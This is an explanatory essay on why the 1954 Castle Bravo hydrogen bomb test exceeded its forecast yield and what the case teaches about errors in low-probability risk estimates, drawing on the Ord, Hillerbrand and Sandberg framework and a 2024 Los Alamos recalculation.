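# Castle Bravo's underestimated yield as a lesson about errors in risk estimates

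## The 1954 test and the usual explanation of its yield

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954. Its yield, the energy released by the explosion, was 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT), about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and the largest of any American test. The designers, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had expected about half that or less. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands that the planners had thought safe. Most histories attribute the excess yield to lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel that the designers supposedly treated as inert. That explanation is now in dispute because *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports modern calculations that contradict it. In work on catastrophic risk, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and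 Anders Sandberg cite the test as a case of capable scientists getting an important calculation wrong.

Bravo was the first of six tests in Operation Castle, which Joint Task Force 7, a combined military and civilian body, ran in the spring of 1954. The United States had set off one hydrogen device before, Ivy Mike, in November 1952. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, but it weighed 80,000 pounds, needed refrigeration and filled a three-storey building. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller device that a bomber could carry, and Castle became a search for an American design that could be made into a weapon. Bravo used solid fuel, so it needed no refrigeration, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) point out in their official history, *Castle Bravo*, that the device was still an experiment and not yet a weapon. Los Alamos lacked the data to design practical bombs of this size, so it gave Bravo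 more instruments than any other shot in the series.

### What the designers expected

Published figures for the forecast yield differ. A planning schedule for the series gave Bravo a range of 4 to 8 megatons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article that discusses the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, gives 5. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives 6 in *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014), and Los Alamos National Laboratory itself gives 6 to 7. Bates and Chadwick write only that the actual yield was roughly twice the forecast, which would put the forecast near 7.5.

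The size of the error depends on which forecast is used. The actual yield of 15 megatons was three times a forecast of 5 megatons, 2.5 times a forecast of 6, a little over twice a forecast of 7, and slightly under twice the top of the planning range. Loose rounding adds to the confusion. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, describes 15 megatons as "nearly three times" six in a passage that Pierce (2024) quotes. Six is the middle of the planning range and the most common figure, so "two and a half times the forecast" is probably the safest short statement.

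These numbers are all best estimates, but the designers had also calculated an upper limit. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the task force's scientists asked Los Alamos for the largest yield that safety planning should allow for. Los Alamos replied in a telegram of 18 February 1954 with a figure about equal to Bravo's actual yield, and gave a substantially lower figure as the most probable yield. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, privately suspected that the device might exceed even 15 megatons and set the distances for aircraft accordingly, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have saved lives. An earlier essay, *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013), gives 6 megatons as the "maximum predicted yield", but the telegram, sent eleven days before the shot, is better evidence. The yield surprised people who had been working from the central estimate, but it was within the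 range the designers had calculated.

### The lithium-7 explanation

Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which is hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus. Tritium, which is hydrogen with two neutrons, fuses readily with deuterium, but it is radioactive and half of any stock decays in about twelve years. Using lithium avoids this problem because neutrons striking it make tritium during the explosion.

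Lithium has two stable forms, or isotopes, and they behave differently. Natural lithium is more than 92 percent lithium-7, and separating out the rarer lithium-6 was expensive. Bravo's fuel was a compromise of about 40 percent lithium-6 and 60 percent lithium-7. Three reactions matter to the story:

- lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium
- lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + neutron
- tritium + deuterium → helium + fast neutron

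Neutrons of any speed can split lithium-6, and the reaction releases energy. Splitting lithium-7 absorbs energy, so only a fast neutron can do it. Bates and Chadwick show from modern data that only lithium-6 yields tritium when the neutron's energy is below about 3 million electronvolts (MeV). At 14 MeV, the energy of neutrons from tritium-deuterium fusion, lithium-7 yields roughly ten times as much tritium as lithium-6.

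According to the usual explanation, the designers expected the lithium-6 to produce tritium and assumed that the lithium-7, the other 60 percent of the lithium, would be inert. Once fusion began, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well. This produced unexpected tritium, which fused with deuterium and released more fast neutrons. Each split lithium-7 nucleus also released a neutron, slower than the one it had absorbed but still able to make tritium from lithium-6.

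Retellings often wrongly shorten all this to "lithium-7 fusion". The neutron breaks the lithium-7 nucleus apart, and the resulting tritium fuses with deuterium. *The Black Hole Case* gives a different incorrect account, in which lithium-7 emits two neutrons and becomes lithium-6, adding to the fuel. In the standard account, the extra fuel is tritium.

Bates and Chadwick found this explanation in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular histories, including Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, which quotes Harold Agnew, a physicist on the Castle tests who later directed the laboratory. The measurements also made it easy to believe. A reaction's cross section measures how likely a neutron is to cause it, and physicists state it for these reactions in millibarns, or thousandths of a barn. On 1 March 1954, the day of the test, a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of 50 millibarns for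 making tritium from lithium-7 with 14 MeV neutrons. By July a colleague had put the figure at 325, close to the modern value of 302. An estimate that bore directly on the fuel had risen more than sixfold in about four months, just after a bomb had exploded with more than twice its expected force.

That sixfold jump somewhat overstates the change in knowledge, because the March estimate covered only one of the routes by which the reaction can proceed. It is also unclear whether anyone at Los Alamos literally assumed that lithium-7 was inert. Bates and Chadwick judge that physicists knew enough about its excited states by 1954 to expect some tritium from it, although the physicists' computer treatment of the reaction was very crude. Wellerstein, replying to a reader of his 2013 essay, doubted that the designers had simply "ignored" the isotope. He observed that they were already planning to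 test a device with far more lithium-7 and must have made at least rough calculations of how it would burn.

### The other Castle tests

That device was Romeo, the second shot of the series, which used natural lithium as its fuel. The table compares the forecast and actual yields for all six tests. The actual yields come from the *Castle Series Fact Sheet*, and the first column of forecasts comes from the schedule as of February 1954. The revised forecasts come from a schedule that the task force issued on 14 April, after Romeo and Koon had taken place.

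| Test | Lithium-6 in the fuel's lithium | February forecast (megatons) | Revised forecast (megatons) | Actual yield (megatons) | Actual yield ÷ February forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 40% | 6 | none | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 7.5% (natural) | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.75 |
| Koon | 7.6% (natural) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union | 95% | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Yankee | 40% | none for this device | 9.5 | 13.5 | not applicable |
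| Nectar | not published | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

Other Castle shots also exceeded their predicted yields. Romeo exceeded its February forecast by a slightly larger factor than Bravo did, and Union's yield was about double its forecast. Bravo's success made the device first planned for Yankee obsolete, so the task force replaced it, and the substitute exceeded the revised forecast by about 40 percent. Nectar's yield matched the designers' prediction almost exactly.

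Koon, by contrast, gave only about a ninth of the yield in the February schedule. It was the one device in the series from Livermore, the newer of the two American weapons laboratories. Martin and Rowland (1982), in *Castle Series, 1954*, cite a description of it as almost a "fizzle". Proportionally, this was a far larger error than Bravo's, but it hurt nobody and few people outside the field remember it. The full series suggests that the designers' calculations could be badly wrong in either direction, though low guesses were more common. Someone who knows only about Bravo could conclude that designers of the day habitually guessed low.

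The table also offers a rough check on the lithium-7 explanation. Romeo fits it well, since its fuel held the most lithium-7 of any of the overshooting devices and its yield exceeded the February forecast by the widest margin. Union does not fit, because only about 5 percent of its lithium was lithium-7, yet it still produced around twice the designers' first prediction. Union's forecast, at least, must have left out something besides lithium-7, and Bravo's could have left out the same thing.

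### The fallout and its causes

Fallout is the radioactive debris that settles out of an explosion's cloud. Bravo's fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours, and dangerous amounts kept falling for the next twelve. The task force evacuated Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed. A lower figure of 239 is also cited, but it covers only those on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utirik. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes the health effects as serious and long-lasting, and Rongelap became uninhabitable.

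The fallout also reached Americans. The film badges of 28 servicemen on Rongerik registered up to 78 roentgens, a measure of radiation exposure, when the operation's limit was 3.9 in any thirteen weeks. Martin and Rowland also count 37 sailors on two ships with radiation burns to the skin. All 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, suffered radiation sickness. One of them died that September, though Wellerstein notes a continuing dispute over whether the radiation or the medical treatment killed him.

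The fallout forecast was separate from the yield estimate, and it failed for reasons other than the unexpected size of the explosion. The forecasters assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere at about 60,000 feet. They thought anything higher would stay aloft or take more than twelve hours to come down, by which time it would have thinned out and lost much of its radioactivity. Ivy Mike had seemed to support this, since searchers could account for only about 5 percent of its debris. Wellerstein offers a simpler explanation, that the wind had carried the missing debris north over open sea while the monitoring covered only the other side.

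The forecasters built in extra caution for Bravo. They allowed for twelve hours of significant fallout where experience suggested six, counted finer particles than before, and widened the danger zone at its edges. None of these margins addressed the assumption about where the debris would start. Bravo's cloud climbed past 115,000 feet and spread to roughly a hundred miles across, and coarse particles fell from its top far sooner than the forecast allowed. The site made the problem worse because the device stood on a coral reef, and coral, as Wellerstein explains, breaks into pieces heavy enough to fall quickly.

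The wind has been blamed more than it should be. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press on 31 March 1954 that the wind had shifted off its predicted course, and Wellerstein repeated in a 2014 essay that it changed. Two weeks after Strauss spoke, the task force's own review found the forecast essentially correct. The winds at the heights that mattered had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, in an unlucky direction but within the normal error.

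Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the excess yield only worsened the contamination, and that the inhabited atolls would have received fallout even at the predicted yield. They base this on the Union test, which yielded 7 megatons, close to the prediction for Bravo, and whose cloud also rose deep into the stratosphere. The comparison is weaker than they suggest. Ten minutes after detonation, Union's cloud was 45 miles across and Bravo's was 75, so Union's covered little more than a third of the area. Every Castle test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap, which supports their claim that some fallout would have arrived. But measurable contamination is not necessarily dangerous, and a Bravo of 6 megatons might have exposed the islanders to much less fallout.

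## How a possible flaw in the argument changes a tiny probability

The Bravo forecasts described what the device would do if the reasoning behind them was right, and every calculated risk depends on the same condition. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008; published in a journal in 2010) worked out what this implies when the calculated probability is tiny and the possible loss is enormous. Their argument is general and needs only elementary probability.

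### The formula

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for the report's argument being sound. The report's authors can calculate only how likely X is if their argument holds, which is written P(X|A). Someone deciding whether to run the risk needs P(X), the probability that the catastrophe happens at all. A standard rule of probability connects the two:

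P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

The first product covers the possibility that the argument is sound. The second covers not-A, the possibility that the argument contains an error in the general theory, in how it applies that theory or in the arithmetic.

Ord and colleagues fill in the unknown terms with rough guesses. Because the report looks very solid, they put the chance that its argument is flawed at one in a thousand. They think the catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and put that probability at one in a thousand too. The chance of a catastrophe with a sound argument is then just under one in a billion, and the chance of a catastrophe with a flawed argument is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the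 report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed. A report that gave a probability of zero would need nearly the same correction, because the chance of a catastrophe with a flawed argument would still be one in a million.

Had the report given 10 percent instead, the same two guesses would turn it into 9.99 percent. Rearranging the formula shows why the effect is so small:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(not-A) × [P(X|not-A) − P(X|A)]

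The difference in the brackets cannot be larger than 1, so the correction cannot be larger than P(not-A), which here is a tenth of a percentage point. A correction of that size would barely change an estimate of 10 percent, but it could be far larger than an estimate of one in a billion. The stakes also matter. Ord and colleagues remark that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not justify this kind of analysis. The same chance of a billion deaths does, because the expected toll is a thousand deaths.

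### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers, as evidence on P(not-A). In 2007 Murat Cokol and colleagues found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. That rate understates error because some journals check papers more closely than others. According to Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011), Cokol's group found that prominent journals retract more papers, while obscure ones are more likely to leave flawed papers unretracted. The group estimated that if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01. The worked example uses the bottom of that range, one in a thousand.

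Raw retraction rates have risen a great deal since then. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found that journals and conferences had retracted 0.12 percent of the works they published in 2021, and that the rate had doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992. Their data cover all fields, so a biomedical rate is a closer comparison with Cokol's figure. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 6.0 retractions per 10,000 papers in the biomedical index PubMed between 1999 and 2022, roughly ten times the old MEDLINE rate.

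This does not show a tenfold rise in honest error. Ord and colleagues set fraud aside, and could cite a study in which unintentional errors accounted for 62 percent of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Misconduct may now account for most retractions. Of the 381 cases that *Retractions in Rheumatology* examines, 75.3 percent involved misconduct and only 14.9 percent were data errors without misconduct. If that smaller share held across all of science, which is a big assumption, honest data errors would account for only about two retractions per 10,000 papers published in 2021. Venturini and colleagues also cannot separate worsening conduct from better detection. They found that two or three publishers accounted for half the retractions of 2021 papers, so the overall figure is weak evidence about a careful risk assessment.

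Retractions also miss most mistakes, since a journal withdraws a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a lower bound, and cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results were wrong. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran an automated checker on 2,500 published papers in artificial intelligence. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and between 24 and 36 percent of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one potentially substantive mistake. When the researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes by hand, 263 were real. But their "substantive" category includes anything likely to confuse a typical reader, such as a dataset described as a hundred times its true size, so the share of papers with false conclusions could be far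 below a quarter.

None of these fields is much like weapons physics, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016) gives some reason to doubt that they are much less prone. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, dividing the gap between them by their combined stated uncertainty. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed the usual bell curve, the gap would exceed five times the uncertainty in about one in 1.75 million comparisons. It did so in 3.3 percent of comparisons in nuclear physics and 2.4 percent in particle physics.

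Bailey's result is more relevant than any retraction count. Events that should almost never happen occurred tens of thousands of times more often than the stated uncertainties implied, because those uncertainties left out mistakes and unknown effects. The result does not determine P(not-A) for a particular report, since a bad measurement doesn't always invalidate the conclusion drawn from it. Still, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error looks too low for a single argument that nobody has checked independently.

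### What remains if the argument fails

The other unknown, P(X|not-A), matters just as much, but there is far less evidence for its value. Johnson (2017) leaves it out in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. Using error rates from *Probing the Improbable*, he suggests a chance of between one in a hundred and one in ten that the safety assessment of a particle collider is wrong. He adds that a wrong assessment would not make the machine dangerous, but he treats the chance of error as the upper limit on the risk. That limit is correct, but the risk would reach it only if every flaw meant disaster.

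A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for confidence but does not make disaster likely. People then fall back on what they would have believed without the argument. If they already had other good grounds for thinking the catastrophe nearly impossible, losing the argument matters little. The table keeps the reported figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and changes only P(X|not-A).

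| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | Compared with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 times higher |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times higher |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 2 times higher |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | no change |

The estimated risk ranges from alarming to no higher than the original estimate, although the argument is equally reliable in every row. Ord and colleagues say the most difficult term to estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Their thousandfold increase depends on that probability as much as on the error rate.

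The probability people would assign to an outcome without the argument varies from case to case. Someone who discarded the forecast for Bravo would have faced a wide range of possible yields, and could easily have believed in 15 megatons because Ivy Mike had already yielded 10.4. People would assign a much lower probability to a catastrophe that has never happened and that nobody would have suspected without some speculative theory.

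Many flawed arguments also have true conclusions. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the writer Gwern collects cases from mathematics and finds that faulty proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims. An editor of a reviewing journal reportedly thought that most new results were true, but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers and repaired all but one without major changes to the theorems. Gwern admits that these are anecdotes, and false claims do get published. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein keeps a list of errors in published proofs, and one entry from October 2026 records counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups, which means that the claims themselves are false.

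Mathematicians often have other reasons to believe a theorem before they prove it, which may be why their conclusions hold up even when the proofs are flawed. Gwern contrasts this with psychology, where bad methods usually lead to wrong results. A risk assessment could resemble either, depending on how much evidence of safety exists apart from its argument.

Both P(not-A) and P(X|not-A) depend on which errors not-A includes. If it includes every slip in a paper, P(not-A) is large, but P(X|not-A) is small because most slips are harmless. If it includes only errors that undermine the conclusion, P(not-A) is smaller and P(X|not-A) is larger. Someone who bases P(not-A) on a count of all mistakes, but estimates P(X|not-A) as though each one were critical, will exaggerate the risk.

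### Objections to the method

Extra uncertainty is as likely to lower an ordinary estimate as to raise it, and it slightly lowered the one in the 10 percent example. But a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so practically any estimate of the probability if the argument is flawed will be higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers an estimate that is very close to certainty. Gwern describes an opposite bias in the size of the loss. No disaster can kill more than everyone, so if one is expected to kill everyone, any error in the death toll must be an overestimate. Both effects can be present at once, but halving the death toll does little to offset a thousandfold increase in probability.

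Another complaint is that the doubt never goes away, since any new argument might also be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that it never reaches zero, but reply that independent arguments can shrink it. Suppose a second argument also gives a probability of one in a billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is still one in a thousand, the overall probability drops from one in a million to about two in a billion.

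If the arguments share errors, much of this gain disappears. Suppose both rely on the same measurements, and when the first fails, the second also fails one time in ten. Both then fail once in 10,000 times, and the overall probability is about one in ten million, fifty times higher than if their flaws were independent. A third argument that uses the same measurements would not help if those measurements were wrong.

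Complete independence is hard to achieve. Bailey observes that researchers can never change all their apparatus, methods, theory and staff between one measurement and the next, and that expectations may influence supposedly independent experiments. In his data, national laboratories that compared important measurement standards without knowing one another's results disagreed by more than five times the stated uncertainty in 6.2 percent of comparisons, nearly twice the rate in nuclear physics. Nuclear physicists may agree more partly because they know what answer to expect, though the two sets of measurements also differ in other ways.

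Different checkers can miss the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. On the usual account of Bravo, the designers' mistake was also an omission. Ord and colleagues suggest that replication, independent models and teams of designated critics could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, which seems optimistic for omissions.

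Lotteries show that people can know very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues accept this, citing the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that otherwise nobody could run one. But a lottery limits both unknown terms, the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of the event if it is, in ways that aren't possible for a disaster that can happen only once. The organisers design the draw to produce particular odds and can compare winners with tickets sold, so a serious error is unlikely to last. And even if the draw were crooked, an ordinary ticket holder would be no more likely to win.

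*Probing the Improbable* also applies the method to itself. It supposes a 90 percent chance that the paper is wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure. This is a good answer to general doubt about the method, but it doesn't address doubt about the inputs, which is more serious because the formula itself follows from the axioms of probability. A critic who accepts the method but puts P(X|not-A) at one in a million will get only two in a billion.

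### Pencils and Pascal's mugging

The remaining worry is that the method would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links the pencil to disaster, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. The expected losses from dropping it and not dropping it cancel out, so people can do either.

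The reply works only if nobody has proposed a mechanism for the harm. Johnson makes the same distinction in discussing a physicist who compared fears about the collider to the chance, allowed by quantum mechanics, of a pen falling through a table. He argues that such a bare possibility applies to everything, so it has no bearing on any particular decision. The collider's critics, however, had described a specific process by which that machine might cause harm. Once someone has done that, running the machine and leaving it off no longer look equally dangerous, and the risk needs an estimate.

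But anyone can make up a mechanism. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment introduced by Yudkowsky, a stranger threatens to use secret powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. His story is almost certainly false, but the pencil reply does not work against him. He has named refusal as the dangerous choice, so the two sides no longer balance exactly, and he can always raise the number of victims to make up for a low probability. If his threat makes refusal more dangerous by only one chance in 10²⁰, threatening 10³⁰ people gives an expected loss of ten billion lives.

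*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that very large dangers deserve attention even at low probabilities, and it considers the same objection, Pascal's mugging. It answers that the objection is irrelevant to the risk from artificial intelligence because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues cannot use that answer because they are writing about tiny probabilities.

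A limit on the possible loss helps their argument more. Their main example counts only the 6.5 billion people then alive. With that limit, a probability of one in 10²⁰ means less than a ten-billionth of an expected death, while one in a million still means 6,500 expected deaths. The mugger's threat can then be dismissed, but the risk in the worked example still matters. However, they also say that the loss of all future generations may be the greatest part of the harm. Counting those generations raises the limit, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, and makes much smaller probabilities matter again.

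Even with a limit in place, someone with a far-fetched story can call one in a thousand a modest guess for P(X|not-A), and the formula will then give a serious risk. The mugger's threat deserves a far lower number, but that number has to come from evidence about the proposed mechanism, not from the formula. The evidence includes whether anything like it has ever happened and whether it conflicts with things people have good reason to believe.

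## What kind of error Bravo was, and whether lithium-7 caused it

P(not-A) combines several kinds of mistake, and a check that catches one kind may miss another. Ord and colleagues therefore divide a risk argument into three parts. The theory is the general science, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies the theory to a particular case, such as an asteroid approaching the Earth. The calculations work out what the model implies. T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. The argument is sound only if all three hold:

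P(A) = P(T,M,C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

P(M|T) is the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is. P(C) has no such condition because people can do correct arithmetic on a bad model. Suppose P(T), P(M|T) and P(C) are 99.9, 99 and 99 percent. The argument then has a 97.9 percent chance of being sound, and perfect arithmetic would raise that only to 98.9 percent.

A theory or model is "adequate" if it is accurate enough for the question. Newtonian mechanics works for most asteroids but not for electrons in atoms. The same model can be adequate for one question and inadequate for another. Bravo's designers correctly predicted that their device would work, but they were badly wrong about its most probable yield.

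Risk analysts more often separate model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it leaves out mistaken theories and faulty arithmetic. They treat a wrong parameter as one way a model can fail.

### An example of each error

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat passes through rock. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Ord and colleagues point out that the same omission today would be a failure of model, since physicists now know about that heat. The category therefore depends partly on what people knew at the time.

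Their example of a calculation error is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost at Mars in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used Imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. They misname the spacecraft the "Observer", but this doesn't affect their argument.

Nobody has reliable statistics on how often risk assessors make such slips, so Ord and colleagues use data from hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill. Studies found errors in 1.2 to 31 percent of cases, with a median of about 5 percent. Of those errors, 15 to 40 percent involved the dose, which means staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Ord and colleagues think risk assessors are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but not by many orders of magnitude. They suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. At that rate, an argument with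 30 such calculations would contain at least one mistake about 3 percent of the time.

Computer programs are a closer match for weapons work than hospitals are. Ord and colleagues cite a search routine in Java's standard library that programmers used for nine years before anyone found an error, which appeared only with very large lists. A weapons code could likewise work on familiar cases and fail on an unusually large one.

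Computers can now check long mathematical arguments line by line. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how this exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof of the classification of finite simple groups. But such checking reduces only errors of calculation and logic, so it would not reveal that a model of a bomb had left out a reaction. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that the computer checks a translation of the argument, which may differ in meaning from the original.

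### Why Bravo counts as a failure of model

If the lithium-7 explanation is correct, the designers had the right general physics but applied it too narrowly, which is why Ord and colleagues call Bravo a failure of model rather than theory. They value the example because the work was in a hard science and the designers knew how much was at stake.

By the standard they apply to Kelvin, the label is right only if the designers could have known about the reaction. They probably could have, since Bates and Chadwick trace the relevant knowledge of lithium-7's excited states to a survey published in 1952. The much better estimate of July 1954 also came mostly from existing measurements, so a careful analyst might have produced something like it before the test.

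The paper's description of the physics is less reliable than its classification. It credits the designers with understanding "the involved theory of alpha decay" and says they neglected the decay of lithium-7. But lithium-7 is stable. In alpha decay, an unstable nucleus spontaneously emits a helium nucleus, whereas lithium-7 breaks up in a bomb because a fast neutron hits it. One of the fragments is a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, which may be where the confusion began. "Decay" is not entirely wrong, since the neutron can leave the nucleus in an excited state that then falls apart, but the relevant theory is that of neutron reactions. The mistake spread to *The Black Hole Case*, which cites Ord and colleagues for the example and also writes of lithium-7's decay.

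Ord and colleagues also write that lithium-7 contributed "the bulk of the explosion's energy", but splitting a lithium-7 nucleus uses up about 2.5 MeV. The tritium this produces then fuses with deuterium, releasing 17.6 MeV. Fast neutrons from the fusion also split the uranium in the casing around Bravo's fuel, releasing a great deal more energy and most of the radioactive debris. Fission supplied an estimated 189 of the 440 megatons released by all atmospheric tests, or 43 percent, according to *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident*. That average does not give Bravo's own share, but a bomb built this way would have drawn a large part of its energy from fission.

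The claim can be read more generously. Ord and colleagues give the forecast as 4 to 8 megatons, so the excess was 7 to 11 megatons, or roughly half to three-quarters of the total yield. If lithium-7 caused the whole excess, including the extra fission that followed from its tritium, it was indirectly responsible for about that share. On this reading, the claim depends entirely on the lithium-7 explanation being true.

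### The 2024 recalculation

Bates and Chadwick, both at Los Alamos, traced how physicists learned the cross section for making tritium from lithium-7. Few laboratories had a source of 14 MeV neutrons, and serious interest in how lithium reacts with them began only in 1953. The values below are for neutrons of about 14 MeV.

| Date | Basis of the figure | Cross section (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
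| 1 March 1954 | First published observation, covering one route only | 50 |
| July 1954 | Analysis of mostly existing measurements | 325 ± 75 |
| Late 1954 | Direct count of the tritium produced | about 300 |
| Today | Standard reference value | 302 |

This history shows that the designers had poor data on lithium-7, but not that the poor data made the forecast wrong, because a badly known quantity may have little effect on the result. Testing whether the data did so requires calculating the explosion with the correct cross sections.

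Los Alamos has now done this with its modern computer codes. Bates and Chadwick report that lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to Bravo's yield. Because this contradicted what they call the "folklore", they asked Livermore for an independent check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's own codes on the same problem and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick therefore deny that the designers' crude treatment of lithium-7 caused a factor-of-two error, and in their abstract they call the usual explanation "false".

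The result is surprising, since a 14 MeV neutron makes far more tritium from lithium-7 than from lithium-6. Bates and Chadwick do not explain it, but their figures suggest a possible reason. Neutrons lose energy as they bounce off light nuclei, and lithium-6 is especially likely to capture a neutron that has slowed to about 0.24 MeV. Its cross section at that energy is about 3,200 millibarns, against 302 for lithium-7 at 14 MeV. Bravo's lithium was 40 percent lithium-6, so averaged over all the lithium nuclei, the cross section for making tritium from lithium-6 with a slowed neutron is about 1,290 millibarns. That is about seven times the average of 180 for making it from lithium-7 with a fast neutron. Lithium-6 could therefore have remained the main source of tritium if enough neutrons slowed down in time. This rough comparison does not show how many did, and it cannot replace a simulation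 of the bomb.

Bates and Chadwick can only guess at the real cause, but they suggest "material equations of state", the formulas that relate a material's pressure, density and temperature. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion compresses the fusion fuel, and denser fuel burns faster. If the designers' formulas understated how far the materials would compress, their forecast would have been too low even with perfect data on lithium. But few documents explain how the laboratory resolved the discrepancy at the time, and Bates and Chadwick warn that nobody may ever fully understand the discrepancy.

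The high yield of Union, whose fuel held little lithium-7, somewhat supports this view. An error about how solid fuel compresses could have made the forecasts for Bravo, Romeo and Union all too low. *The Black Hole Case* attributes Romeo's high yield to the same mistake as Bravo's, but a different shared error would explain it equally well.

The task force also raised Union's forecast in April 1954, after Bravo and Romeo. Union's device contained little lithium-7, so the designers do not seem to have blamed lithium-7 alone at that point. Perhaps they had found a broader fault, or perhaps they had no diagnosis and simply increased every figure after two large surprises.

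### How far to trust the recalculation

The calculations behind the 2024 finding are not public. Bates and Chadwick cite an internal Los Alamos report for them and give the result in a few paragraphs of a paper mostly about measurements. Spivey (2026), in *An academic approach*, an article in the laboratory's magazine, lists the detailed studies, including Rambo's "An Investigation of the Bravo Surprise". They appeared in one issue of the classified journal *Weapons Review Letters*. The same issue has a new calculation of Union, which might show whether it and Bravo exceeded their forecasts for the same reason. The laboratory published 14 of the issue's 35 papers openly, but not these.

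The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* said that the reason for the miscalculation "remains classified", although popular books had been giving the lithium-7 explanation for years.

Bates and Chadwick omit the two numbers that matter most: the yield that modern codes calculate for Bravo, and how far that yield falls if lithium-7 is made inert. Without the first, readers cannot tell whether the codes reproduce the 15 megatons. Without the second, "not very significantly" could cover a range of contributions. Lithium-7 would have to account for about half the yield to explain an error of a factor of two on its own. If it accounted for a tenth, or 1.5 megatons, adding it to a forecast of 7.5 megatons would give only 9 and leave 6 unexplained. The usual explanation would then not account for the whole error, though the designers would still have missed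 a real effect.

The division into theory, model and calculation also helps in judging the Livermore check. Using a second laboratory with its own codes protects well against programming mistakes, but less well against a mistake in the model, because both teams may have used the same description of the device and the same nuclear data. If a record from 1954 misstated the materials or dimensions, both sets of codes could give the same wrong answer. It is also unclear whether Rambo knew the Los Alamos result before he began.

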